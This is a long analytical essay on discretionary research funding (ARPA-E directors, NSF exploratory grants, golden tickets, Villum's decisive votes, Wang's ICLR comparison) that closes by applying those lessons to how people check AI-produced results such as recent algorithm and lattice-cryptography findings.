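The case for the divisive proposal is stronger if the manager already funds a project like the 4, 4, 4 proposal. Suppose that project and the 4, 4, 4 proposal use the same chemistry, which has a 25% chance of working, and that each team has a 60% chance of success if it does. One team alone has a 15% chance of hitting the target. Adding the second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 21%. Adding the divisive proposal instead, which uses a different chemistry, raises it to 32%.

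The power to stop projects also helps. If each project costs $3 million, and the first $1 million pays for an experiment that would show whether the sceptic was right, the manager would stop the divisive project in a third of cases, saving $2 million each time. That project would then cost $2.3 million on average.

A funder that needs most of its projects to produce something useful should still choose the proposal that scores 4, 4 and 4. The argument also gives no reason to fund a proposal that scores 2, 2 and 2 because all three reviewers distrust unconventional work. To fund that proposal, the manager has to believe that all three reviewers are wrong.

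### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined the agency's internal records from 2009 to 2015. They excluded open calls, where several directors chose together, leaving 1,216 full proposals with about three reviews each. Reviewers scored each proposal's impact, technical merit, team and management plan from 1 to 5, and Goldstein and Kearney combined these into an overall score. Directors selected 31% of the proposals.

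The study compared directors' choices with what a strict ranking by average score would have funded. If a director chose nine proposals, the cut-off was the ninth-best average score in that programme, and any chosen proposal below it counted as "promoted". Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

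These departures are less drastic than they sound, because the spread of scores Goldstein and Kearney report implies that about half of the variation in average scores was reviewer noise.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. The study estimates that a director would have been about 23 percentage points more likely to fund the 5, 5, 1 proposal than the 4, 4, 4 one. That figure is an extrapolation, since few proposals divide reviewers so sharply. A version of the model that uses only the highest and lowest scores puts the difference at 8 points. When Goldstein and Kearney drop proposals with fewer than three reviews, the link between disagreement and funding is no longer statistically significant, but the link between the highest score and funding gets stronger. They therefore conclude that directors look for at least one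 champion and don't mind a detractor.

They also checked whether 15 words in the reviews, such as "risky" and "unproven", predicted selection. Once they held the average score constant, only "creative" did. If one reviewer in three used it, the proposal's chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. But only 2% of reviews contained the word, and in a test of 15 words there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. "Novel", which appeared in a fifth of reviews, made no detectable difference.

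Azoulay and colleagues call discretion "an antidote to novelty bias", on the premise that disagreement among reviewers is a sign of novelty. That premise looks doubtful, because reviewers did not disagree more about novel proposals in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, and Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. Disagreement may be a better sign of risk, since Wang also cites an experiment in which the scores of 605 experienced reviewers varied more for riskier research.

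There is better evidence that directors fund ideas that reviewers dislike. Goldstein and Kearney repeated the ranking using each proposal's lowest score and then its highest. About 28% of the funded projects (46) missed the cut-off on all three rankings, so even a funder that counted only the most favourable review would have rejected them.

### What the projects produced

Goldstein and Kearney then compared promoted projects with the other funded ones. They counted publications, patent applications and "market engagement", which includes private investment, new companies, further government partnerships and commercial products. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, adjusted for programme, organization type and award size.

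| Outcome | All projects | Low average score | Low lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 (±15) | −2 (±17) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 (±23) | −14 (±13) |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 (±17) | +1 (±15) |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 (±14) | −11 (±12) |
| All three | 8% | −2 (±15) | −4 (±10) |

Projects with low average scores did about as well as the rest, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion did no significant harm in the short term. But the estimates are imprecise, and these projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. The only clear difference was that projects whose lowest score was low, such as the 5, 5, 1 proposal, were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. One such result among 15 comparisons could easily be luck, but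 it is a reason not to assume that backing divisive proposals is harmless.

Even exactly equal results would be hard to interpret. Directors may have been good at spotting promising proposals among the low scorers, or the scores may predict results so poorly that choosing at random would have worked just as well. Distinguishing these explanations would require outcomes for the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, but Goldstein and Kearney had outcomes only for funded projects. Wang likewise points out that the study doesn't compare discretion with other ways of allocating the same number of awards.

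None of these outcomes shows that a novel idea was right. The oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended, and a new energy technology can take decades to reach wide use. A patent application shows that somebody thought an invention was worth protecting, and private investment shows that somebody expected it to make money. A team can also publish a paper about why its idea failed. Goldstein and Kearney expect that promoted projects may eventually have more extreme results, with more complete failures and a few very large successes. Counting the projects with at least one patent application would miss this pattern.

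ARPA-E's programmes have numerical targets. Meeting them is a much more direct test of correctness than a citation count, because reviewers' opinions of an idea don't affect whether, for example, a battery reaches a given cost. However, Goldstein and Kearney did not compare how often promoted and high-scoring projects met their technical targets.

### Changing and stopping projects

According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), directors rate each running project every quarter. A project is rated green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. Over the period studied, 55% of ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

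A red rating does not stop a project automatically. The director tries to find out why the team missed the milestone, and may then revise, postpone or drop that milestone. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. On average, directors increased budgets by $0.2 million and extended projects by half a year, which is more generous than the model's reputation suggests. They ended 25 projects early, 22 of them on a red rating. The National Academies give the total number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another. The lower figure is probably right, since ARPA-E had started only 471 projects by then, and it would mean directors stopped about 11%.

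A red project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, so an automatic rule that ended every project at its first red rating would have stopped many that were about to improve. Waiting for two red ratings in a row would spare those projects, but if the odds stayed the same, about a third of the projects it stopped would also have improved a quarter later. A better rating is not the same as success, though, and the director who gives the rating can also relax the milestone.

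*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or budget they had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management limits the risk of funding uncertain projects. It probably does, but the cut itself can also do damage, since a team that planned for three years and gets two may finish nothing.

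Stopping a project early can also be a false rejection, and nobody sees what the project would have produced. Mario Capecchi needed about four years to get convincing data on gene targeting. Completed ARPA-E projects lasted 2.7 years on average, including extensions. A manager with good judgment might have seen slow progress as a reason to extend Capecchi's work, but a strict two-year milestone could well have ended it.

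### Small grants without outside review

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried a much simpler form of discretion. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let program officers fund a proposal of a few pages without sending it to outside reviewers. Each award was at first limited to $200,000 over two years. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013), an evaluation that the NSF commissioned, reports that officers made 4,972 awards worth $284 million in total.

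Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results, using citations, interviews with experts and a survey. They had no comparison group because they thought a valid one was impossible. They had guessed beforehand that about 10% of projects would have significant outcomes and 1% spectacular ones, but they did not measure how often ordinary NSF grants produce such results. They conclude that the scheme was highly successful, and also that so many successes suggest officers were still too cautious. Without a comparison group, the 10% figure can't establish either conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists nonetheless cites the evaluation as showing that the scheme was "wildly effective", in a proposal for managers who make only small, fast grants.

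Some evidence, based on opinion, suggests that the grants went to work that ordinary review would have rejected. Nearly all the NSF staff whom Wagner and Alexander interviewed said the scheme let them support ideas that might have failed in peer review. An assessment of an earlier pilot also concluded that its projects might have failed, often because the ideas were still undeveloped. One award paid for a test in Greenland of whether polar ice could serve as a neutrino detector. The idea was right, and the IceCube observatory at the South Pole now uses it to detect neutrinos. This is a good candidate for a case in which discretion helped novel work that proved correct, though it is unclear whether a panel would have refused to fund the test.

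NSF officers hardly used their power. The agency allowed them to spend up to 5% of its funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency did not reward officers for taking risks. Goldstein and Kearney similarly point out that ARPA-E's directors could have avoided risk by following the reviewers. Program managers evidently need a reason to overrule a panel as well as the authority to do so.

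The scheme's rejections are also unusually hard to study. In 2005 officers funded 76% of the proposals they received, over three times the rate for reviewed proposals, because most applicants had talked to an officer before applying. Officers did the real selecting in those conversations, so an idea they discouraged would not appear in the figures.

### Objections and replies

One person's blind spots can shape a whole programme. Directors chose about 30% of projects against the score ranking in some ARPA-E programmes and 91% in another, so a lot may depend on who is in charge. Defenders reply that managers don't work alone. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for no one to challenge it. Gerbi (2023) argues in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* that fixed terms make frank criticism easier, because colleagues aren't competing for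 promotion. Turnover also limits how long one person's taste can dominate. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them.

These replies help, but colleagues can share a blind spot too. ARPA-E recruits directors mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 whom the National Academies studied were men. Evidence from hiring also suggests that discretion can make choices worse. The National Academies cite a study of companies that used a hiring test, in which the people whom managers hired despite low scores left sooner than those with higher scores. But a hiring test may be more accurate than three reviews of a research proposal, in which case hiring managers would have less to gain by overruling the test than program managers would by overruling reviewers.

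Favouritism is harder to rule out, because a manager's job is to know the people in a field and bring them together. For ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, DARPA's Robert Taylor chose a team that seemed a better "cultural fit" than Raytheon, a large defence contractor. That choice worked out very well, but a manager could use the same words to justify funding friends. At ARPA-E, another director takes over when there is a conflict of interest, and the outside reviews leave a record that others can use to check a decision. Accountability is weaker after the fact because, as Azoulay and colleagues note, a programme's failure need not affect the manager's next job, although a bad reputation among researchers might.

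The model also needs a steady supply of very good managers. Defenders say the job attracts them because they can direct far more money than they could in industry, and the agencies can hire outside the usual civil service rules. This has worked on a small scale. DARPA has one manager for about every $30 million of its annual budget. At that ratio, the NIH's 2016 budget of $32 billion would have required over 1,000 managers. With terms of three to five years, the agency would have had to replace 200 to 350 of them every year.

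Some research has no goal that a manager could set. Azoulay and colleagues think the model is unsuitable for basic research such as high-energy physics. They also think it is unsuitable for the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how far the initiative has "revolutionized" the understanding of the brain. They recommend the model only as one part of a country's funding system. The need for a goal also disadvantages ideas that don't fit a problem a manager has already chosen. About 11% of teams that sent a concept paper to ARPA-E's targeted programmes were eventually successful, compared with about 2% in its open calls, which accept ideas from any area of energy technology.

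### Results from ARIA and other agencies in 2025 and 2026

ARIA is still expanding, and in 2026 it advertised for its third cohort of programme directors, who will start in May 2027. There seems to be no published evaluation yet of whether its directors choose more novel work than a panel would, or whether that work was right. This is unsurprising, since the agency is young and even six years of data revealed little about ARPA-E.

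Public scrutiny has mostly concerned who benefits from the research. In September 2026 a House of Lords committee pressed ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, about partnerships with US organizations, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026) found that ARPA-E had not always made the site visits it needed to enforce a rule on manufacturing inventions in the US. The finding suggests that hands-on management can be inconsistent, but it is not evidence about the quality of the projects.

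*Advice for New Scientific Funders* (Buck, 2022) urged two newer agencies, ARIA and its US health equivalent ARPA-H, to produce better evidence by varying their methods from the start so that evaluators could compare the results. Azoulay and colleagues suggest varying the length of managers' terms, the frequency of reviews, and the size and duration of projects. An agency that collects review scores could also test the director's discretion. In each programme, it could fund a few high-scoring proposals that the director had turned down, and check years later whether they or the director's own choices had come closer to the programme's target.

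## Letting one reviewer overrule the panel, or funding further down the list

ARPA-E's directors looked for proposals with at least one champion among the reviewers. A single-reviewer override, often called a golden ticket, lets the champion rather than the director decide to fund a proposal, even if the rest of the panel would reject it. The wild cards in the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme worked this way. Denmark's Villum Foundation, a private funder, has used overrides since 2017, and the NSF plans to test them. The closest thing to a test so far, a study of rejected conference papers, suggests that a funder with a few extra awards would get more citations on average by giving them to the panel's runners-up than by letting single reviewers choose.

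### When a lone supporter deserves extra weight

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) suggest in *Choose Your Moments* that funders may be conservative partly because they average review scores. Novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so their averages are lower even when one reviewer loves them. Feliciani, in *Wildcard in the review panel*, describes an override as a way to fund a proposal that one reviewer thinks is exceptionally promising but fears the panel will overlook.

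Averaging does not ignore the lone supporter, though, because a high score raises the mean. An override makes sense only if that score deserves more weight than the mean gives it. If reviewers' errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, it doesn't. The best estimate of a proposal's merit then depends only on its mean score:

$$E[q_i\mid s_{i1},\dots,s_{in}] = E[q_i\mid \bar{s}_i]$$

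A proposal with scores of 7, 3 and 3 is then no better a bet than one with 5, 4 and 4.

An override makes sense only if reviewers differ in what they know or in how much they dislike unconventional work. Even then, someone has to decide which reviewer to trust, since the panel's one real expert could be the proposal's supporter or one of its sceptics. A golden ticket leaves that decision to the reviewers, and a reviewer with only one ticket has a reason to save it for the proposal they are surest about.

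An override does little to offset a penalty that all reviewers share. In the earlier 100-proposal example, 20 proposals are unconventional, and strict ranking gives them between 6% and 7% of the awards. Suppose three independent reviewers produced each average score, and each reviewer gives a ticket to their favourite of 50 proposals with the same mix. If every reviewer applies the penalty, the favourite will be unconventional about 8% of the time, compared with 20% for a reviewer who does not apply it.

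Panels often reject proposals that have a supporter. Wang found that 53 (22%) of 239 unfunded proposals to the SNSF had at least one vote above the funding boundary.

### The Villum Experiment

The Villum Experiment funds unconventional ideas in the natural and technical sciences at Danish institutions. According to the Villum Foundation, it makes about 50 grants a year of up to 2 million Danish kroner (roughly US$300,000) for up to two years. The review works like this:

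1. Three members of a panel of 21 scientists, none with connections to Danish research, rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it. They do not deliberate, as Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, point out.
2. They rate its originality, its potential impact and its suitability for the scheme. On the Villum Fonden review sheet for 2022, a suitable idea was one "unlikely to be fit for conventional research project programmes".
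3. Each panel member may cast one decisive vote per round.
4. The foundation ranks the proposals by score, taking the decisive votes into account.
5. Staff and a working group check the top applicants' CVs for relevant expertise, and the board makes the final decision. The check has never disqualified anyone.

Villum Fonden tells reviewers in its instructions that it "strives to grant" every application that receives a decisive vote, but it does not guarantee funding.

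In 2025 the Villum Foundation put a draw before the review, as Freiraum does in Germany. It had worried that panel members had too many proposals to read and that too few applicants were winning. The foundation received 1,207 expressions of interest and drew 350, and those applicants could then submit a full proposal. It ran the project titles through a public formula that produces unpredictable numbers and selected the 350 projects with the lowest numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the draw.

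The 2025 round led to 52 grants, according to *Villum Experiment Grants Awarded to Two NAT Researchers* (Svennevig, 2025). Applicants had a 29% chance of being drawn, those drawn had about a 15% chance of being funded after review, and the overall chance was 4%. In 2023, before the draw was introduced, 49 of just over 400 applicants, or about 12%, won grants, according to *The unorthodox research ideas still have golden days* (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The draw slightly improved the odds for people who wrote a full proposal, but the short first stage attracted about three times as many applicants.

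It is hard to tell how many projects the decisive vote has saved from rejection. The review *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers used the vote to choose 31% of the grants in one round. But panel members rate proposals independently and don't know which ones the others dislike, so some votes probably go to proposals that would have won anyway.

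A rough calculation suggests that most votes might go to proposals that would have been funded anyway. With 350 proposals, each panel member reads about 50. If scores follow bell curves and any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.3, a reviewer's favourite would rank in the top 15% without the vote nearly 80% of the time. The foundation's four-step rating scale would probably lower this figure, as would reviewers who save their vote for an odd idea they expect the others to dislike. If the 31% includes every funded proposal that had a vote, the votes could have rescued as few as one grant in 15. The Volkswagen Foundation's jurors, by contrast, discussed proposals before using their wild cards.

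Research on the scheme has mostly asked grantees about their experience. For *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) interviewed 24 grantees, according to Aarhus University. Without prompting, grantees described their research under the scheme as "fun" and their work on mainstream grants as "less fun". They also found the scheme's conditions less intrusive. Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and a survey to examine how grantees perceived risk, Wang reports. These answers reveal little about the effect of giving one reviewer a decisive vote, because anonymity and the scheme's focus on unusual ideas could explain them just as well.

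### The NSF's plans

In 2023 the NSF's technology directorate described a golden ticket, and the agency began working with the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, on tests of new ways to fund high-risk proposals. *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, from rebuilding.tech, calls the resulting golden-ticket experiment private and warns that the NSF might not publish the results.

In April, the NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed a Metascience Unit that would, among other things, "trial the use of Golden Tickets to make bolder bets on novel ideas". The White House's *Science* (2026) praised the NSF's technology directorate for running controlled experiments on alternatives to traditional peer review. According to the policy news service FYI, it also recommended golden tickets to other agencies and said the directorate was already piloting them. In September, the NSF announced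 an Office of Metascience that will assess new initiatives, "scaling what works and retiring what does not".

Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the same budget request would cut the NSF's funding by 54%. The agency would make about 2,900 competitive awards, compared with 7,400 in 2025. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before. If this one passed, many more good proposals would fall below the funding line, and every golden ticket would take money from one of them. The trials will therefore need to compare the proposals funded by golden tickets with those they displace. Wang notes that the NSF's proposal includes no outcome evaluation.

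### Five ways to choose among rejected papers

Wang compared papers in this way using 10,625 that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. The main analysis leaves out 2020, when reviewers could give only four scores. ICLR publishes every reviewer's score, even for rejected papers, and other researchers can still cite those papers.

Wang imagined that ICLR had a few extra places each year, and compared five rules for filling them:

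- **Panel mean:** take the papers with the highest average score.
- **Highest score:** take the papers with the best single review.
- **Score variance:** take the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- **Minority support:** take the papers with the largest gap between the highest and second-highest scores, after subtracting the gap one would expect from the paper's mean and number of reviewers. This is the stand-in for a golden ticket.
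- **Lottery:** draw at random from all the rejected papers.

Suppose there is one extra place and four rejected papers, each with three reviews.

| Paper | Scores | Mean | Highest | Variance | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 7, 3, 3 | 4.33 | 7 | 5.3 | 4 |
| C | 7, 7, 1 | 5.00 | 7 | 12.0 | 0 |
| D | 8, 6, 2 | 5.33 | 8 | 9.3 | 2 |

A ranks first by panel mean, D by highest score and C by variance. If the expected gap is 1 point for all four papers, B's gap exceeds it by 3 points and D's by 1, so B ranks first by minority support. The lottery gives each paper a 25% chance of being picked.

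Wang judged the choices by citation percentile, a paper's rank among all of that year's submissions by citations over the next two or three years. The table shows how far each rule beat the lottery when the extra places equalled 10% of the papers ICLR had accepted, with 95% intervals in brackets. The two-year figures are based on 686 extra papers.

| Rule | Gain after two years | Gain after three years |
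|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) | +11.1 (7.9 to 14.1) |
| Highest score | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) | +9.0 (6.4 to 13.3) |
| Score variance | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) | +3.6 (0.5 to 7.1) |
| Minority support | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) | −1.1 (−4.8 to 1.9) |

After two years, choices based on the panel mean were 7.75 percentile points (4.35 to 11.09) ahead of those based on minority support, which did about as well as drawing lots. Wang called two rules equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within 5 points either way, and the interval for minority support and drawing lots ran from −3.3 to 0.6. With half as many extra places, the interval reached −5.5, so the two no longer met the criterion. Wang set the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, so the intervals matter more than whether the rules met it.

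The good result for the highest score does not clearly support champions, because a paper with one very high score usually has a high mean too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that was predictable from the mean and the number of reviewers, the highest score lost its advantage.

Wang tested the same idea more directly by pairing papers from the same year with the same number of reviewers and exactly the same mean score. In each pair, only one paper had a review at or above the level that usually led to acceptance. For example, one might have scores of 7, 3 and 3, and the other 5, 4 and 4. In the 698 pairs with known outcomes, the papers with a strong supporter were 0.17 percentile points ahead (−2.60 to 2.76), which is no clear difference.

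Score variance did 3.0 points better than minority support (0.5 to 6.0). Variance is high whether a lone reviewer loves a paper or hates it, so a lone detractor may be a better sign than a lone supporter. If so, funders might do better to let reviewers overrule one hostile score than several lukewarm ones. Wang did not test such a rule, and variance still did 4.7 points worse than the panel mean.

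### How far this applies to real golden tickets

The title of Wang's paper, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, goes further than the data, which include neither funding nor golden tickets. A reviewer deciding where to use a ticket may know things that a score doesn't convey. Scores also contain noise that tickets avoid, because a reviewer who scores every paper generously still has to choose a favourite when given only one ticket. Wang could not tell whether a lone high score came from such a reviewer or from an enthusiast, because ICLR gives reviewers a new anonymous name for every paper.

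Tickets are also scarce in practice, and Wang's results are least precise when there are few extra places. When the extra places equalled 1% of accepted papers, choosing by minority support did 3.8 points better than the lottery, but the interval ran from −6.6 to 10.4. At that level, the data can't show whether minority support does better or worse than a lottery.

Wang also could not find citation records for 30% of the rejected papers, and nearly all of those papers are from 2022 or later. If they include the papers that lone supporters were right about, minority support could be much better than it looks, but they would have to be very unusual. For minority support to beat the lottery by 5 points, its choices without a record would need to rank about 18 points above the average rejected paper. In the years up to 2022, when Wang found 86% of the outcomes, the panel mean's lead over minority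 support was even larger, at 11 points.

The most serious limitation is the use of average citations. Supporters of golden tickets hope for a few breakthroughs, which barely change an average percentile. If one in every 100 papers selected on minority support had moved from the middle of the citation ranking to the very top, the average would have risen by only half a percentile point. Those breakthroughs could be a very good return for a funder, but Wang's intervals are several times too wide to detect such a small rise.

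Conference reviewers judge finished work, whereas grant reviewers judge plans. It is unclear whether this makes letting one reviewer overrule the panel a better or worse idea for grants. A lone supporter of a plan may see a possibility that others miss, but with less evidence available, the supporter's mistakes are also harder to catch.

A funder that already uses tickets could learn much more by honouring only some of them. For example, it could ask every reviewer to name a proposal, set aside those that would win anyway, and draw lots to decide which of the others to fund. The remaining money would go to the runners-up. Following both groups and the proposals that lost would show what the tickets add. Villum could probably do this, but with at most 21 votes a year it would need many rounds.

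### Disagreement among funded projects

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) studied 227 funded grants to see whether applications that had divided reviewers later earned more citations. Wang reports that they found no link, whether they measured disagreement by the standard deviation or range of the scores. Average scores did correlate moderately with later citations in a sample of the same size from a biological-sciences funder.

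This agrees with the ICLR results but adds little to the case against overrides, because standard deviation and range can't distinguish a lone supporter from a lone detractor. Both measures are the same for scores of 7, 3 and 3 as for scores of 7, 7 and 3. Xie and colleagues (2024), again according to Wang, did find that inconsistent scores were associated with more citations at ICLR, even among rejected papers.

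Together, these studies suggest that disagreement among reviewers is at most a weak sign of value. ARPA-E's experience doesn't contradict this, because its directors could read the reviews and judge who was right.

### Moving the funding line

If runners-up are better investments than proposals that only one reviewer favours, a funder with money to spare could fund further down the ranked list. It could use the scores reviewers have already given, without new votes or a lottery.

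The NIH's heart institute funded further down its list when the 2009 US stimulus law gave it extra money. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 project grants that the usual funding line would have excluded with 458 that met it. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, but Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of the others.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. Smaller grants often look better per dollar, because the first part of a budget tends to achieve more than the last. If the 165 projects were slightly weaker, their smaller budgets could have hidden it. Projects just below the line are also the least informative ones to compare, since noise alone could have put many of them there. Still, the institute seems to have had no clear reason to regret funding them, which is a good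 argument for more money or for smaller grants to more people.

Danthi and colleagues' comparison suggests that funders lose little by going somewhat further down the list. Wang's suggests that if they do, they should follow the panel's order rather than pick proposals with one strong supporter, at least if they care about average citations. Neither study measured whether the extra research was novel or correct.

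Lowering the funding line helps unconventional proposals only slowly, because it uses the same scores that penalized them. In the 100-proposal example, raising the number of awards from 20 to 22 gives unconventional work about 0.2 more awards on average. Drawing the two extra awards at random from the 80 rejected proposals would give it about 0.5 more. All the proposals in the example are equally good, so the draw does no worse than the ranking there, but in Wang's data a draw did 6.6 percentile points worse. An unbiased panel would give unconventional proposals four of the original 20 awards. The funder would have to fund 42 of the 100 proposals to reach four by lowering the line alone, which would take more than twice its original budget.

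## What the funding experiments suggest for judging AI outputs

None of the funding experiments tested how people should judge AI outputs, so they bear on that question only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in some ways, since people who review AI outputs also have too little time, disagree with each other, and may mark down a correct answer because it departs from the accepted approach. But a grant only lets someone try an idea, while approving an AI system's answer means relying on it, so a lottery is useful for different things in the two cases.

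### Permission to try and permission to rely

Suppose an AI system produces solutions to technical problems, and reviewers reject 84 unconventional ones, of which 30 are correct. Nobody knows which 30. An overseer who copied the funding lotteries might accept 21 of the 84 at random. On average this would let in

$$21\times\frac{30}{84}=7.5$$

correct solutions and 13.5 wrong ones. The overseer could instead send 21 at random to a deep check, meaning a slower and costlier test such as replication, re-derivation or a machine-checked proof. If the check is reliable, it recovers the same 7.5 correct solutions and admits no errors.

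Let $p$ be the share of rejected solutions that are correct, $v$ the value of using a correct one, $c$ the harm from relying on a wrong one, and $k$ the cost of a deep check. The average gain per solution is

$$\text{random approval: } pv-(1-p)c \qquad\qquad \text{deep check: } pv-k$$

Here $p$ is about 0.36, so random approval is worthwhile only if a wrong solution does less than 0.56 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That might be true of suggested titles for a talk, but it won't be true of drug doses. The deep check is better than random approval whenever it costs less than about 0.64 times the harm from a wrong solution.

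A research grant of size $g$ costs the same whether or not the idea works, so its average gain is $pv-g$. This is the formula for the deep check, with the size of the grant in place of the resources the check uses. In effect, a grant pays for a test of the idea. Mario Capecchi's grant let him find out whether gene targeting worked before anyone had to rely on it. The closest counterpart of a funding lottery is therefore a lottery for deep checks, in which AI outputs are chosen at random for more scrutiny. The results of that scrutiny should then determine which outputs people use.

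Real checks make mistakes, but they can still remove most wrong solutions. If a check passes 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, 21 checks let through about 6.8 correct solutions and 0.7 wrong ones, compared with 13.5 wrong ones without the check. It matters more that the check doesn't repeat the original reviewers' preferences. A second panel that also dislikes odd solutions would mostly reject the same ones, whereas the result of a replication doesn't depend on whether an approach is fashionable.

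### The refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

A recent result in computer science is a good example of AI work that reviewers could easily have doubted. It concerns two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ points in a network, and the textbook method takes time proportional to $n^3$. Researchers had hypothesized that nobody could lower those exponents.

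Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered an algorithm that lowers the running-time exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) to 2.9995, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent alone would reduce the work by about 1%, and the algorithm has enormous fixed overhead, so for now the result matters for theory rather than practice.

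Experts strongly expected the opposite. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, reproduces notes from about two years earlier that call both hypotheses "widely believed". The main reasons given are that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and that the writer thought none existed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. That experience might have led an expert to dismiss Claude's version as another dead end, or made them unusually able to see why it worked.

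The new step was small enough for people to examine closely. Fast methods for multiplying matrices split the problem into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips every piece that contributes only to entries nobody needs. Researchers had already proved that a fast enough method for this task would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths, which they took as evidence that the task was hard. Because those proofs already existed, a reviewer had only the new algorithm to check, even though it refuted two famous hypotheses.

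Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, leaving out some slightly faster versions because they were much more complicated. Their rewriting lets other people understand why the proof is valid. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

This case shows that an AI system can be right when most experts expect the opposite. Like Capecchi's project, it doesn't show how often reviewers reject such work, and nobody seems to have rejected this result.

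A machine check confirms only the formal statement in the file, so a person still has to compare that statement with the result people care about. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked theorem is weaker than the one it announced, and that Anthropic used AI models to compare its formal proof with the printed one. Comparing two statements takes much less work than checking a long proof, so it is a good use of a human reviewer's time.

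The repository Hexagon lists Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with the label "Human understanding: some parts". This practice is sensible because a reviewer who can only accept or reject may turn down a correct proof that is hard to follow. A separate label for understanding lets the reviewer record that a proof is correct and also that it is hard to follow.

### The panel on Anthropic's lattice results

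Even when a result is certainly correct, people have to decide what to do about it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and should resist quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found these results. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems about structured lattices, the basis of the US cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

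Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mostly discusses what the results mean for people who use the standards. The new attack would currently need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

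The gap between theory and practice arises because the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component of a lattice, while the two standards keep that size fixed at 256 and add more components to increase security. Ryan (2026) also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits.

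A company could have accepted every line of the proof and still not known whether to replace its encryption. To decide, it needed an estimate of the resources the attack would require, which the panel made with help from AI models, and a guess about the future. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, because existing systems are far easier for a quantum computer to break. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A hybrid reduces $c$ in the formula above, because the data should stay safe if only one scheme fails. Similarly, an overseer who can't rule out an error in an AI's answer may be able to limit how much depends on it.

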